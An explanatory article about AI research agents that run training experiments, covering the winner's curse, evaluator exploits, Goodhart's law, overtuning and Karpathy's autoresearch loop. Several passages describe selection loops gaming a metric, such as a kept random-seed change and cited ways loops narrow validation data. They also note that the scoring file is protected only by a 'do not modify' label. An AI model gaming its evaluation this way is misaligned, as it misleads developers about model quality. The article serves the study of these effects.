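# AI research agents that run training experiments, and how they change the selection of models

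## How models are selected during development, and what agents change

An AI research agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that proposes machine-learning experiments, launches them and evaluates the results, with little or no human input between steps. By 2026, companies and academic groups were using such agents to train many versions of a model and decide which one to keep, a job researchers used to do themselves. The job is tedious by hand. Salesforce AI Research's *SFR-VibeTrain*, which introduces an agent for it, lists the usual steps: find or clean a dataset, adjust a launch script, submit the job, watch the logs, compare the results, change one setting and start again. An agent can repeat these steps far more often than a person can. The effect on the quality of the final choice is harder to tell, and depends on how models are selected.

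### The two loops

Suppose a team wants a small language model that summarises news articles. It collects several thousand articles, each with a good summary, and starts training. For every word of a reference summary the model gives a probability, and the training program turns these probabilities into a single number, the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(wᵢ)

θ stands for the model's weights (the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour), wᵢ for the i-th of N words, and p_θ(wᵢ) for the probability the model assigned to that word given the article and the summary so far. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the words in the reference summaries. An algorithm then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), and takes the next batch of articles. The size of each move depends on η, the learning rate. This process, called the inner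 loop, repeats thousands of times and produces one model.

In the outer loop, which surrounds the inner one, the team changes something, trains a model, measures it, and keeps or discards the result. The team uses this loop to make the choices that stay fixed during the inner loop, such as which articles to train on, how large to make the network, what learning rate to use and when to stop. Together, these choices make up the recipe. Our team trains a model with every combination of five learning rates and four mixtures of articles, a sweep of twenty runs that produces twenty candidates to compare.

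A candidate can be a training method or a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. If each of the twenty runs saves ten checkpoints and the team scores them all, it is choosing among 200 candidates, though it would probably report having tried twenty. Chance also adds to the spread of scores. Every run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the articles. Running the same recipe again with a different seed changes the score slightly, even though the recipe is no better or worse.

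The team needs a metric to rank the candidates. Nobody can directly measure how good a summary is, so the team lists the key facts in each article and has a program count how many appear in the model's summary. The metric is the share of facts found. It is a proxy for what the team wants, which is a summary that people can read quickly and trust. The team computes the metric on 500 articles kept out of training (the validation set) and uses the scores to choose a winner. It sets aside another 500 articles as a held-out set and uses them only after the search is over.

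Suppose the winning candidate finds 83% of the facts on the validation set and 80% on the held-out set. Its validation gap is three percentage points. No training algorithm used the validation articles, but they still influenced which weights the team kept, because it chose the candidate that happened to score best on them. Comparing more candidates gives the validation articles more influence over the choice and increases the outer-loop pressure, which is the outer loop's push toward a high score on the chosen metric.

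NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* describes a small campaign with most of these parts. A person asked a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5) to teach a small image-reading model to count coloured stars in generated pictures, and gave it a method and a five-hour budget. An earlier session had tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but accuracy had not improved, and the agent had proposed training on worked examples instead. The agent first tested the original model, which counted correctly in 25.0% of a fixed set of 64 pictures. A short trial run reached 78.1%, a run on 2,048 training examples reached 95.3%, and a run on 4,096 reached 96.9%. From that last run, the agent preferred the checkpoint at step 240 to the final one at step 320 because the two tied on exact accuracy and the earlier one scored slightly higher when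 near-misses earned partial credit.

Training clearly worked here, but the evidence for choosing between the two best runs is weaker. If all the scores come from the same 64 pictures, as the before-and-after comparison implies, those runs differ by a single picture. NVIDIA also calls the 64 pictures "held-out" without stating whether they were used to pick step 240. If they were, they served as a validation set, and the campaign had no held-out set.

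### What an agent changes

Having an agent run the outer loop changes how many candidates are compared, what may be edited, how quickly each result shapes the next attempt, and what share of the results a person examines.

Agents differ most from earlier automation in the range of edits they can make. Software has tuned training runs for well over a decade. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how the settings affect the score and uses it to pick the next settings to try. Successive halving starts many runs with a small amount of compute each, drops the weaker ones and gives the freed compute to the rest. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes both methods as searching over numerical ranges or lists of options that people draw up beforehand. Such a tuner could find our team a better learning rate, but it could not detect that a tenth of the reference summaries belong to the wrong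 articles, or write a new loss function that penalises invented facts.

A research agent with access to the training code can change both a model's design and its numerical settings. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), an analysis of 10,000 experiments, compares such agents to human researchers, who choose the network, the loss, the treatment of the data and the training schedule together and reason about failures as they go. It also acknowledges that an agent that only adjusted numerical settings within a fixed design would offer little beyond the older tools.

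Some agents can change only a few settings within fixed bounds, as in conventional hyperparameter search. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which concerns spacecraft rendezvous and docking, the agent can set, for instance, anywhere from 5 to 5,000 passes through the training data on the rendezvous problem. It cannot change the datasets, the physics or the evaluation, and the baseline is random search over the same settings. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing research agents, lets the agent change more. The agent submits training data, a configuration and, optionally, its own loss function, and receives a checkpoint and a record of the run. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), the agents edit the training recipe's code directly, while an evaluator outside their control measures the results.

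The rule for keeping a result can also change. The common rule is to edit one program, run it, and keep the edit only if the score beats the current best. *GEAR* (2026) argues that this rule discards partly successful ideas, and keeps a population of programs instead. In one variant, the agent decides at each turn whether to run another experiment or rewrite the search procedure.

An agent with wide permission to edit is not necessarily inventive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent frontier models could discover a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye say that AI can already do open-ended optimization of a defined metric. This matters for selection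 because an agent that is better at improving a metric than at having new ideas will put most of its effort into the metric.

The number of candidate models depends on the hardware and on how much effort each run takes. SkyPilot, which develops software for running jobs across many machines, gave one agent 16 GPUs (the processors that do the training) for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 short experiments, of which about 700 were valid. In a simulation of the same search run one experiment at a time, reaching the agent's best validation loss took about 72 hours, roughly nine times as long. SkyPilot was testing its own product, but the figures are plausible.

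Companies now build infrastructure for agents that run training experiments. Salesforce AI Research's *AutoInfra* is a service that runs these experiments for TrainForge, the company's system for deciding what to try next. When TrainForge began running many experiments in parallel, the engineers separated machine management from the research loop so that each experiment could grow independently. Each experiment now uses one programming interface to request a model, generate outputs, compute a loss, update the weights and save the new version. An orchestrator assigns GPUs and moves capacity from idle users to waiting ones, and a database stores requests and results so that work can resume after an interruption. Human researchers at the company can use the same interface to try new data, learning algorithms and schedules.

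Agents take over the setup work that used to limit how many experiments researchers ran, without changing what counts as a good model. A researcher who has to spend an hour setting up each run will not set up 900 of them, and will probably look at the logs of the ones that do run.

Fast feedback is not entirely new, since Bayesian optimisation also uses each result to choose the next trial. Agents add the ability to read an error message, work out why a run crashed, change the code and launch again at any hour. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* treats crashes as part of the evidence that guides later proposals. Fast rounds can also be uninformative. NVIDIA warns that its agent sometimes falls into a cycle of runs that are too short, or use batches that are too small, to produce useful evidence, and the company relies on a person to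 notice this.

When an agent runs the experiments, people can examine a smaller share of the results. Someone who studies twenty runs closely can cover our team's whole sweep, but only about 2% of the experiments that SkyPilot's agent submitted. NVIDIA compares the agent to a capable intern or junior colleague. In its view, the researcher need not understand every line of the code but should have ways to validate the work, and still sets the goal, reviews milestones and makes the final decision. People take no part in the specialist agents' search loop, though the system records each proposal, code edit and measurement for them to read later. An agent may well leave better records than a busy researcher would, but people may not read them.

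### Winners that should not have won

The candidate with the best score is usually a good one. When it isn't, the cause can vary, and a check that detects one cause may miss the others.

In the summariser example, two of the twenty recipes may be equally good, but one scores higher because its seed happened to suit the 500 validation articles. The model from that recipe is a lucky candidate. The team can easily detect this by scoring the model on the held-out set or training the recipe again with new seeds, since its advantage will shrink or vanish. The harm is modest because the model is still about as good as the runner-up, though the team overestimates its quality.

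An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores well because of a flaw or leak in the measurement, not because it does the task. For example, the program that counts facts might look only for names and numbers, and a model might learn to print strings of them without writing sentences. The held-out set won't reveal this flaw because the same program scores it, though a clean held-out set will reveal whether validation articles leaked into the training data. A person who read a few of the summaries or checked where the data came from would have a good chance of noticing either problem.

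Now suppose the team repairs the program so that it counts a fact only when the summary properly states it. One model's summaries include 99% of the facts, but they are almost as long as the articles. The measurement is accurate, and the score holds up on new articles and with new seeds. The model is an edge solution, meaning that it truly does very well on the metric but is extreme in a way its developers did not want. In AI safety, the worry that strong optimization tends to produce such solutions is called edge instantiation. More validation data would not help the team, because the problem is that its metric doesn't include a limit on length.

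The distinction between an exploit and an edge solution is not always clear. Someone who treats the flawed program as the metric could call the strings of names an edge solution. A more useful test is whether the score accurately measures what it is supposed to measure. It does for the overlong summaries, but not for the strings of names, which convey no facts.

Agents could affect each of these in either direction. Selection may become stronger when agents run the outer loop, because there are more candidates to choose from, but 900 near-copies of one recipe are a narrower search than 900 different recipes. Inspection may become weaker as people spend less time reading the logs, though fuller records and automatic checks might make up for this. The winners may become more extreme, or a larger search may mostly find models that are a little better in ordinary ways.

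## What comparing more candidates does to the winner's score

However a team measures its candidates, each score has two parts:

score = true value + error

True value is how good the model is at what its developers want. Error is everything else that moves the score, such as luck in which articles ended up in the validation set, a flaw in the program that counts facts, or a way of scoring well that the developers didn't intend. The team sees only the sum of the two, which is the score, so picking the highest score selects for both high true value and high error. How much of each the winner has depends on the number of candidates, and even more on the shape of the error's distribution.

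### The winner's curse

Suppose all N candidates are equally good, so that only error separates them, and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. The winner is then simply the luckiest candidate. The share of a normal distribution lying more than x standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), and the largest of N draws tends to sit where about one draw in N is left. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N gives

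x ≈ √(2 ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rule has the right growth but runs high, at 2.4 for N = 20. The exact table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.87. For larger N, the formula (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives about 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 candidates and 3.9 for 10,000. A search 500 times as large roughly doubles the winner's luck.

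In the summariser example, an 80% score on 500 articles has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points if each article either passes or fails. With twenty equally good recipes and independent errors, the best score would be about 3.3 points too high on average. Luck alone could therefore explain the three-point validation gap in that example. With 900 recipes, the best score would be about 5.7 points too high.

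Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the winner's score tends to exceed its true value even when every individual estimate is unbiased. This effect is also called the winner's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives several competing definitions of its size. Here, the size is the winner's score minus the winner's own true value. Another definition compares the winner's score with the true value of the best option.

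Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose true value has a standard deviation of 1 and error has one of 0.5, both normal and independent of each other. Scores then have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. True value accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance, so on average 80% of any candidate's lead over the mean is real, including the winner's at every N. With 20 candidates, the winner scores about 2.1 above the mean and is really 1.7 better. With 10,000, it scores 4.3 above and is really 3.4 better. The overstatement roughly doubles, from 0.4 to 0.9, but the larger search still finds a much better model. Under these assumptions, the winner's curse makes the team overestimate the winner, but the winner is still the right candidate to pick.

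Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a version of this for loops that keep a change whenever it scores better. The best of K proposals overstates its gain by

(1 − h²) σ κ_K + E[c]

where σ is the standard deviation of the proposals' measured gains (leaving out any error they share), h² is the fraction of that variance due to real differences, and κ_K is the expected largest of K standard normal draws. With the numbers above and K = 20, the first term is 0.2 × 1.12 × 1.87, or 0.42. The letter c stands for error that all the proposals share because the loop compares each one with the same current version on the same test items. Shared error moves every measured gain together, so it cannot affect which proposal wins, and on fresh items it averages zero.

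These experiments changed a model's instructions, not its weights, but the selection step is the same as in training experiments. In each round, a Qwen language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. The loop used the same small selection set in every round, and held-out accuracy was measured on a separate set of 600 questions. In a preregistered study, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

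The formula predicted well on average. For changes accepted in the first round, using 16 items, the measured gain was too high by an average of 9.1 points, and the formula predicted 9.0. In individual settings the prediction missed by several points, such as one where it was 5.9 and the observed value was 1.9. The prediction also had to account for the acceptance rule, because a loop that keeps only apparent improvements selects for luck a second time. For example, if a single proposal is truly worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the noise, its measured effect is right on average but about 1.5 standard deviations too high when the loop accepts it.

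The larger selection set had a less consistent effect on the final result. On TREC, a question-classification task, the smaller of the two models gained 24.2 points on held-out data when it selected on 256 items and 13.7 when it selected on 16. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it gained little either way. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but over whole runs these did no better than keeping whatever scored highest.

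### A rare exploit

Suppose an evaluator exploit also gives one candidate in 1,000, chosen at random, 10 extra points unrelated to its value. That bonus equals ten standard deviations of true value, which is plausible. If legitimate recipes differ by a percentage point or two of accuracy, a recipe that leaks the answers and goes from 80% to 100% gains about that much.

| Candidates | Winner's score, no exploit | True value, no exploit | Chance that an exploit is present | Winner's score, with exploit | True value, with exploit |
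|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 10% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 63% | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | over 99.9% | 11.7 | 1.3 |

The chance that N candidates include no exploit is 0.999^N, and in that case the winner is as good as in the third column. If there is at least one exploit, an exploit almost certainly wins, because a candidate without one would need a score of around 10 to compete. A lone exploit has an expected quality of zero, because the extra points went to a random candidate. If there are several, the highest-scoring one wins, and 80% of its lead over the others is real. For N = 1,000, the no-exploit case contributes 0.368 × 2.9 ≈ 1.07 and the cases with two or more exploits add about 0.16, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.2.

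The value of the best honest candidate grows with the square root of the logarithm of N, the number of candidates, so each new candidate adds less than the one before. The chance of drawing an exploit grows almost in proportion to N while N is small. Up to about 135 candidates, the gain from searching outweighs this risk, and the winner's expected value peaks there at just over 2.0. It then falls to about 0.8 near 2,600 candidates. After that it rises slowly, because the top-scoring candidates are now all exploits and a larger pool contains better ones. Getting back to 2.0 would take more than 50,000 candidates.

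The decline isn't visible in the winning score, because the average reported score keeps rising. Outcomes are also more uneven than the averages suggest. With 1,000 candidates, about 37% of searches return an excellent model whose score doesn't come from an exploit, and most of the others return an ordinary model with a very high score. A team that checked the top few candidates and threw out the exploits would get the results in the third column, where the larger search is clearly better.

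The same turn appears when a language model writes many answers and a scoring model picks one, a procedure called best-of-n. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), the score keeps rising with the number of answers while verifiable correctness peaks and then falls, even though no model's weights change. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true quality can change as selection strengthens: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline immediately. The curve in the table has one more turn than any of these because its scores come from two groups.

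*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can return only what the original model might have written anyway, so finding a rare exploit depends on how often that model produces it and how many answers the search draws. Similarly, a sweep over fixed settings can select an exploit only if one of its runs happens to produce it. A research agent that edits code may not be limited in this way, because it can identify what raised the score and do more of it.

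### When the error has a heavy tail

In the example, an exploit is worth 10 points and never more. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied errors with no such limit in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically around 10, and the largest of a million is around 100. For standard normal errors, the largest would typically be around 3.2 and 4.9, respectively.

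Write V for true value and X for error, and keep only candidates whose score X + V is at least t. The theorem needs these conditions:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. If the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than the tail of X: for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero.

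Then, as t goes to infinity, E[V | X + V ≥ t] goes to E[V]. Extreme selection leaves the team with a candidate no better, on average, than one drawn at random. The reason is that a huge score comes far more easily from one huge error than from great value. The tail of X is also so flat that a moderately better candidate has hardly any advantage in reaching the threshold. (The theorem concerns a rising threshold and not the best of N, but a larger N has the same effect of raising the score needed to win.)

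If the error X has light tails, the expected value V of the selected candidates instead grows without bound. This holds if P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors, and V is independent of X with a finite mean and no upper limit.

This reassuring half depends on the error being independent of value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal, while the error is normal with variance 4 for candidates whose value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value, but very high scores come almost entirely from the middle group, so the candidates with the highest values lose. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the winner's value at zero. Direct calculation gives 1, because within the middle group the candidates with values closest to 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score.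 Further selection stops helping in either case.

Two related papers agree that the tail of the error distribution and the dependence between error and goal both matter. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normal errors weaken the correlation between measure and goal only very slowly, while power-law errors can turn it negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) constructs a case in which large errors tend to fall on poor candidates. In that case, maximising the measure drives the goal to zero, its lowest possible value, which is worse than picking at random.

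Kwa and colleagues mainly studied the inner loop of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model against a learned score and penalise it for drifting from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the score is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little drift, by occasionally producing an extremely high-scoring output. Limiting drift therefore doesn't prevent a policy from inflating its average score in this way. The result is also relevant to best-of-n, where the drift can never exceed ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

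Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two learned scoring models, partly using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. Other researchers have still seen quality fall under strong selection, an effect called reward-model overoptimization, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between error and value. For training runs, a score between 0 and 100% cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The rare exploit probably describes that case better, since it raises the score by an amount that is limited but still enormous compared with the differences among legitimate recipes.

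### Fixed candidates and adaptive search

So far the N candidates have been a fixed batch. If a team writes down k recipes before seeing any validation score, then with n validation examples every score should be accurate to within an error of order

√(ln k / n)

This is the earlier rule in another form. The random error in one score shrinks as 1/√n, and the largest of k such errors grows as √(2 ln k).

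An agent, or for that matter a person, uses each result to decide what to try next. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, set out how much worse this can be. For a yes-or-no prediction task, the worst-case error after k adaptive queries is of order

√(k / n)

When queries are adaptive, the worst-case error bound grows with the square root of the number of queries, rather than the square root of its logarithm. With 50,000 validation examples and 1,000 queries, and ignoring constants, the bound is about 1.2 percentage points for a fixed batch and about 14 for adaptive queries. With only 500 examples, the adaptive bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

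The worst case comes from a simple attack. An analyst submits k classifiers that guess every label at random. Each should get half the labels right, but by chance some do a little better on the validation set and some a little worse, and the reported accuracies show which. The analyst reverses the predictions of the ones that did worse, then combines all the classifiers by majority vote. Each classifier now has a slight advantage on the validation set, and together these advantages raise the vote's accuracy there well above 50%. Its accuracy on new data is still about 50%. The analyst uses the earlier results only in the last step, when combining the classifiers.

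Sensible developers don't do this deliberately, and it is hard to do well by accident. Feldman and colleagues also proved that the number of queries needed to produce a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of possible labels. Their best attack on ImageNet, an image benchmark with 1,000 labels and 50,000 test images, gained only about 3% after 5,000 queries, even with help from a model that already classified the images well. As a defence, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm for safely reusing held-out data. It also gives guarantees that depend on how short a description of the chosen model can be.

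### Where real training runs depart from the arithmetic

The formulas assume that candidates make independent errors, but in practice their errors overlap. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared every pair of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. Candidates from a large random search over settings, and from a search over network designs, were also highly similar. If one candidate gets a lucky score on a validation set, its near-copies do too, so a thousand near-copies give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score.

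When the test set is large, the bound for a fixed batch can allow many models, even without accounting for their similarity. Mania and colleagues calculated that 50,000 test images are enough to measure about 257,000 models of typical accuracy, all to within one percentage point, with 95% probability. Accounting for pairwise similarity raised the number roughly fourfold. The problem arises with small validation sets, which agents often use because scoring a language model on long tasks is expensive.

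In the example, every candidate's value also came from the same bell curve, so a larger search could always find something better. In practice, easy improvements run out. In Hu and Tang's loops, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace, and a few were catastrophic. If hardly any remaining candidate is truly better, a longer search mostly adds chances for error.

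Reusing a validation set can also reduce the effect of luck. Once a lucky candidate is in the lead, the next one has to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. When their loops replaced a version that had itself won a selection on 16 items, the new version's gain was overstated by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the model for fresh data. The inflated score may also cause real improvements to be rejected, though their evidence on this was unclear.

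The most doubtful assumption for research agents is that the exploit rate stays constant at one in 1,000. An agent that builds each experiment on its best previous result will build on an exploit as soon as it finds one, and most later candidates may inherit the flaw. But the agent might also recognise the result as a bug and fix it, which random search cannot do. The arithmetic does not show which happens more often.

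### Overtuning in sweeps without agents

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) provides a baseline from conventional sweeps. It reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, mostly with models for tabular data, that recorded both validation and held-out results. The runs used random search or a fixed grid of settings.

Their measure, overtuning, separates a harmful choice from a merely inflated score. At any point in a search, the leader is the recipe with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the held-out error of the final leader minus the lowest held-out error of any leader during the search. Suppose the first recipe has a held-out error of 20%, a later leader reaches 15%, and the search ends on a recipe with 16%. Overtuning is then one percentage point. Dividing it by the largest improvement over the first recipe, five points,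 gives a relative overtuning of 0.2, which means that a fifth of that improvement was lost. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first recipe. Overtuning requires a validation gap, but a gap can occur without overtuning, because the scores can all be too optimistic and still rank the recipes correctly.

About 60% of runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% it exceeded 1, so the team would have done better to keep its first recipe. These percentages leave out the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved held-out performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because such small gains make the ratio unstable. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had some in more than half of their runs and severe cases in more than 15%.

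To see what drives the effect, Schneider and colleagues analyzed one of those two collections in detail. It contained 14,400 random searches of 500 recipes each, on ten yes-or-no classification tasks, and varied the learning algorithm, the metric, the amount of data and the validation method. Longer searches made overtuning more likely, but with diminishing effect, and the fitted odds peaked at about 380 recipes, at roughly 2.4 times their starting level. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds almost in half. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many different splits of the data, cut them by nearly 40% compared with a single split. The choice of algorithm made a larger difference than any of these. Compared with a simple linear model, the odds were about five times as high for the worst of three more flexible models and a little over three times as high for the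 best.

Of the methods compared, Bayesian optimisation is the closest to how an agent works, because it adapts to earlier results. Over 250 trials, two Bayesian optimisers overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. One of them also chose recipes with slightly lower regret on held-out data, meaning that the recipes performed closer to the best one in the whole search. Adapting to past scores did not lead to anything close to the theoretical worst case. However, these optimisers could not edit code. The 10% rate of severe overtuning is therefore a baseline for bad luck, and is of little use for estimating how often a search with wider powers would find an exploit.

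## Karpathy's autoresearch loop

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* lets an agent rewrite the code that trains a small language model. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released it in March 2026 as a small open-source project. It runs overnight on a single GPU, without anyone choosing or checking the experiments as they happen.

### How the loop works

The loop relies mainly on three files. The file prepare.py downloads the data and contains the code that scores a model, and nobody changes it during a search. The file train.py contains a small language model, its optimiser and its training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. A person writes program.md, a page of plain instructions on how to do the research.

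The agent edits train.py, trains a model for exactly five minutes (not counting start-up) and reads the score. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and builds the next experiment on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night. The kept edits accumulate in a version-control system, according to Karpathy's launch post, which Tan reproduces in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*.

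The score is the number of bits per byte on a validation text, and lower is better:

bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ)

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave the i-th token (a word or piece of a word), and B is the text's length in bytes. A byte is 8 bits and stores roughly one English letter, so a model that scores 1.0 could compress the text to about an eighth of its size. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the comparison fair if the agent changes the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary splits the text into fewer, longer tokens that are harder to predict, so the loss per token would rise even if the model were just as good.

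Every experiment trains for five minutes, which makes very different edits comparable. A bigger network takes longer for each step, so it only wins if it learns enough more per step to make up for completing fewer of them. The time limit also means that the loop selects for whatever learns fastest in five minutes on one particular GPU. Karpathy points out that results from different machines are therefore not comparable.

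Only a written instruction protects the scoring code: Karpathy labels prepare.py "do not modify".

### What the agent found

Karpathy's first progress chart, which Tan also reproduces, shows 83 experiments and 15 kept edits. The agent halved the batch size, which fits more updates into five minutes. It also added a layer to the network and adjusted several learning rates. On a larger setup with eight GPUs, an agent kept 29 of 276 edits.

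VentureBeat reported that the score fell 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697, in a later overnight run of 126 experiments. The agent began that run by applying four improvements from an earlier session, so the overnight search accounts for only part of the drop.

Karpathy then left an agent to work on a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes, and about 20 of them helped. He applied all of these to a larger model and measured how long it took to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of language tasks. The time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes the larger model as still fairly small.

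Many of the edits changed a number that an ordinary hyperparameter tuner could have changed. Karpathy conceded this on Hacker News, but argued that the agent can rewrite any code and find a good setting without a full sweep. He also described the models as "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open-ended. In a second round, he told the agent to borrow ideas from a related project. The agent added new architectural components, some of which helped, and the time fell further, to 1.65 hours.

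Classical search methods may still be better than language-model agents for plain hyperparameter tuning. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared the two with equal compute, using autoresearch as a test bed. The classical methods consistently beat the agents when the search was limited to a fixed list of settings. Letting the agents edit the code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with models as strong as Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had trouble keeping track of the results of earlier trials. A hybrid of the two approaches did best, even though its language model had only 0.8 billion parameters.

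### How many improvements would noise produce?

Suppose that none of the 700 edits did anything, so that the scores differed only by luck. The loop would still keep some of them. With no real differences, each of the first k scores is equally likely to be the best, so trial k sets a record with probability 1/k. The expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/700 ≈ ln 700 + 0.58 ≈ 7.1

The first score automatically counts as a record. If it comes from the unchanged program, the loop keeps about six useless edits. This number doesn't depend on the size or shape of the noise, provided the scores are independent and never tie.

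The number is this low because the loop stores its best score, even if it was lucky, and never measures it again. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. If the loop reran the current best program before every comparison, a useless edit would beat it half the time, and the agent would keep about 350 useless edits.

Karpathy's agents kept more edits than noise alone would produce. They kept 15 in 83 experiments, 29 in 276 and about 20 in 700, while noise would give about four, five and six. For 700 experiments, the standard deviation of the count from noise is about 2.3, so luck alone is a very poor explanation for 20.

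Fewer than 14 of the 20 may have been real, because each large real gain restarts the count of lucky records. The new record is a typical score for the improved model, so the next edit that does nothing has an even chance of beating it. If ten such gains were spread evenly over 700 trials and all the other edits did nothing, each stretch of 70 trials would add nearly four lucky records, for a total of almost 40. The real figure would be lower because most edits make the model worse, but a list of 20 kept edits could easily contain several that do nothing.

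At least one kept edit improved the score only by luck. The last improvement in Karpathy's first chart came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137, as a commenter in the Hacker News thread and *vibe research* (2026) point out. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which extends Karpathy's loop, lists changing seeds and narrowing the validation data as known ways for single-score loops to game their metric. Autoresearch allows the agent to change the seed but not the file that sets the validation data.

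How much the noise matters depends on its size relative to the gains. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured the noise in a version of autoresearch for Apple computers, using 26 five-minute runs on a Mac mini. Scores for the same recipe had a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, more than the whole improvement in Karpathy's overnight run. His faster GPU completes far more training in five minutes, so the noise in his scores is probably smaller. Luck could explain all of that night's improvement if the standard deviation on his GPU were about 0.011. Even on the Mac mini, some edits clearly worked. Halving the batch size improved the score by about three times the noise, and changing the depth improved it by about nine times.

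A loop could keep an edit only if it wins by a minimum margin or with several seeds. *Who Moved the Frontier?* cites a study of 693 runs of unchanged code, which estimated that a one-seed check with a minimum margin would still count about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

Agents can also measure the noise themselves. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran about 100 autonomous searches on a task that rewards fast training, and gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of the runs the agent measured the noise, and those runs cluster at the top of the results. The measuring may not have caused the better results, because stronger agents may be both more careful and better at the task. In 42 runs the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the loss slightly, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation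 is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can compare two recipes more precisely by giving them the same seed.

### Which gains carried over

The speed-up on the larger model is the best evidence that the two-day run found real improvements. A lucky edit scores well only because it happens to suit one set of random starting weights and the particular validation text. The larger model starts from different weights, and Karpathy judged it by how quickly it reached a target on language tasks, not by the score the agent had been improving. If all 20 edits had been lucky, they should on average have saved no time.

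The test measures the combined effect of the 20 edits, so a few of them could account for the whole 11% while the rest contribute nothing or do slight harm. Checking this would require removing the edits one at a time and retraining the larger model after each removal, preferably with several seeds.

The gains from the 5% warmup (a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training) and seed 137 reportedly did not repeat even in a second session on the small model. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha quotes Karpathy's comment, "These things are fragile." The seed was bound to fail, so the warmup is the more informative result. It is an ordinary, sensible-looking edit, and nothing in its description would have suggested that its gain was luck.

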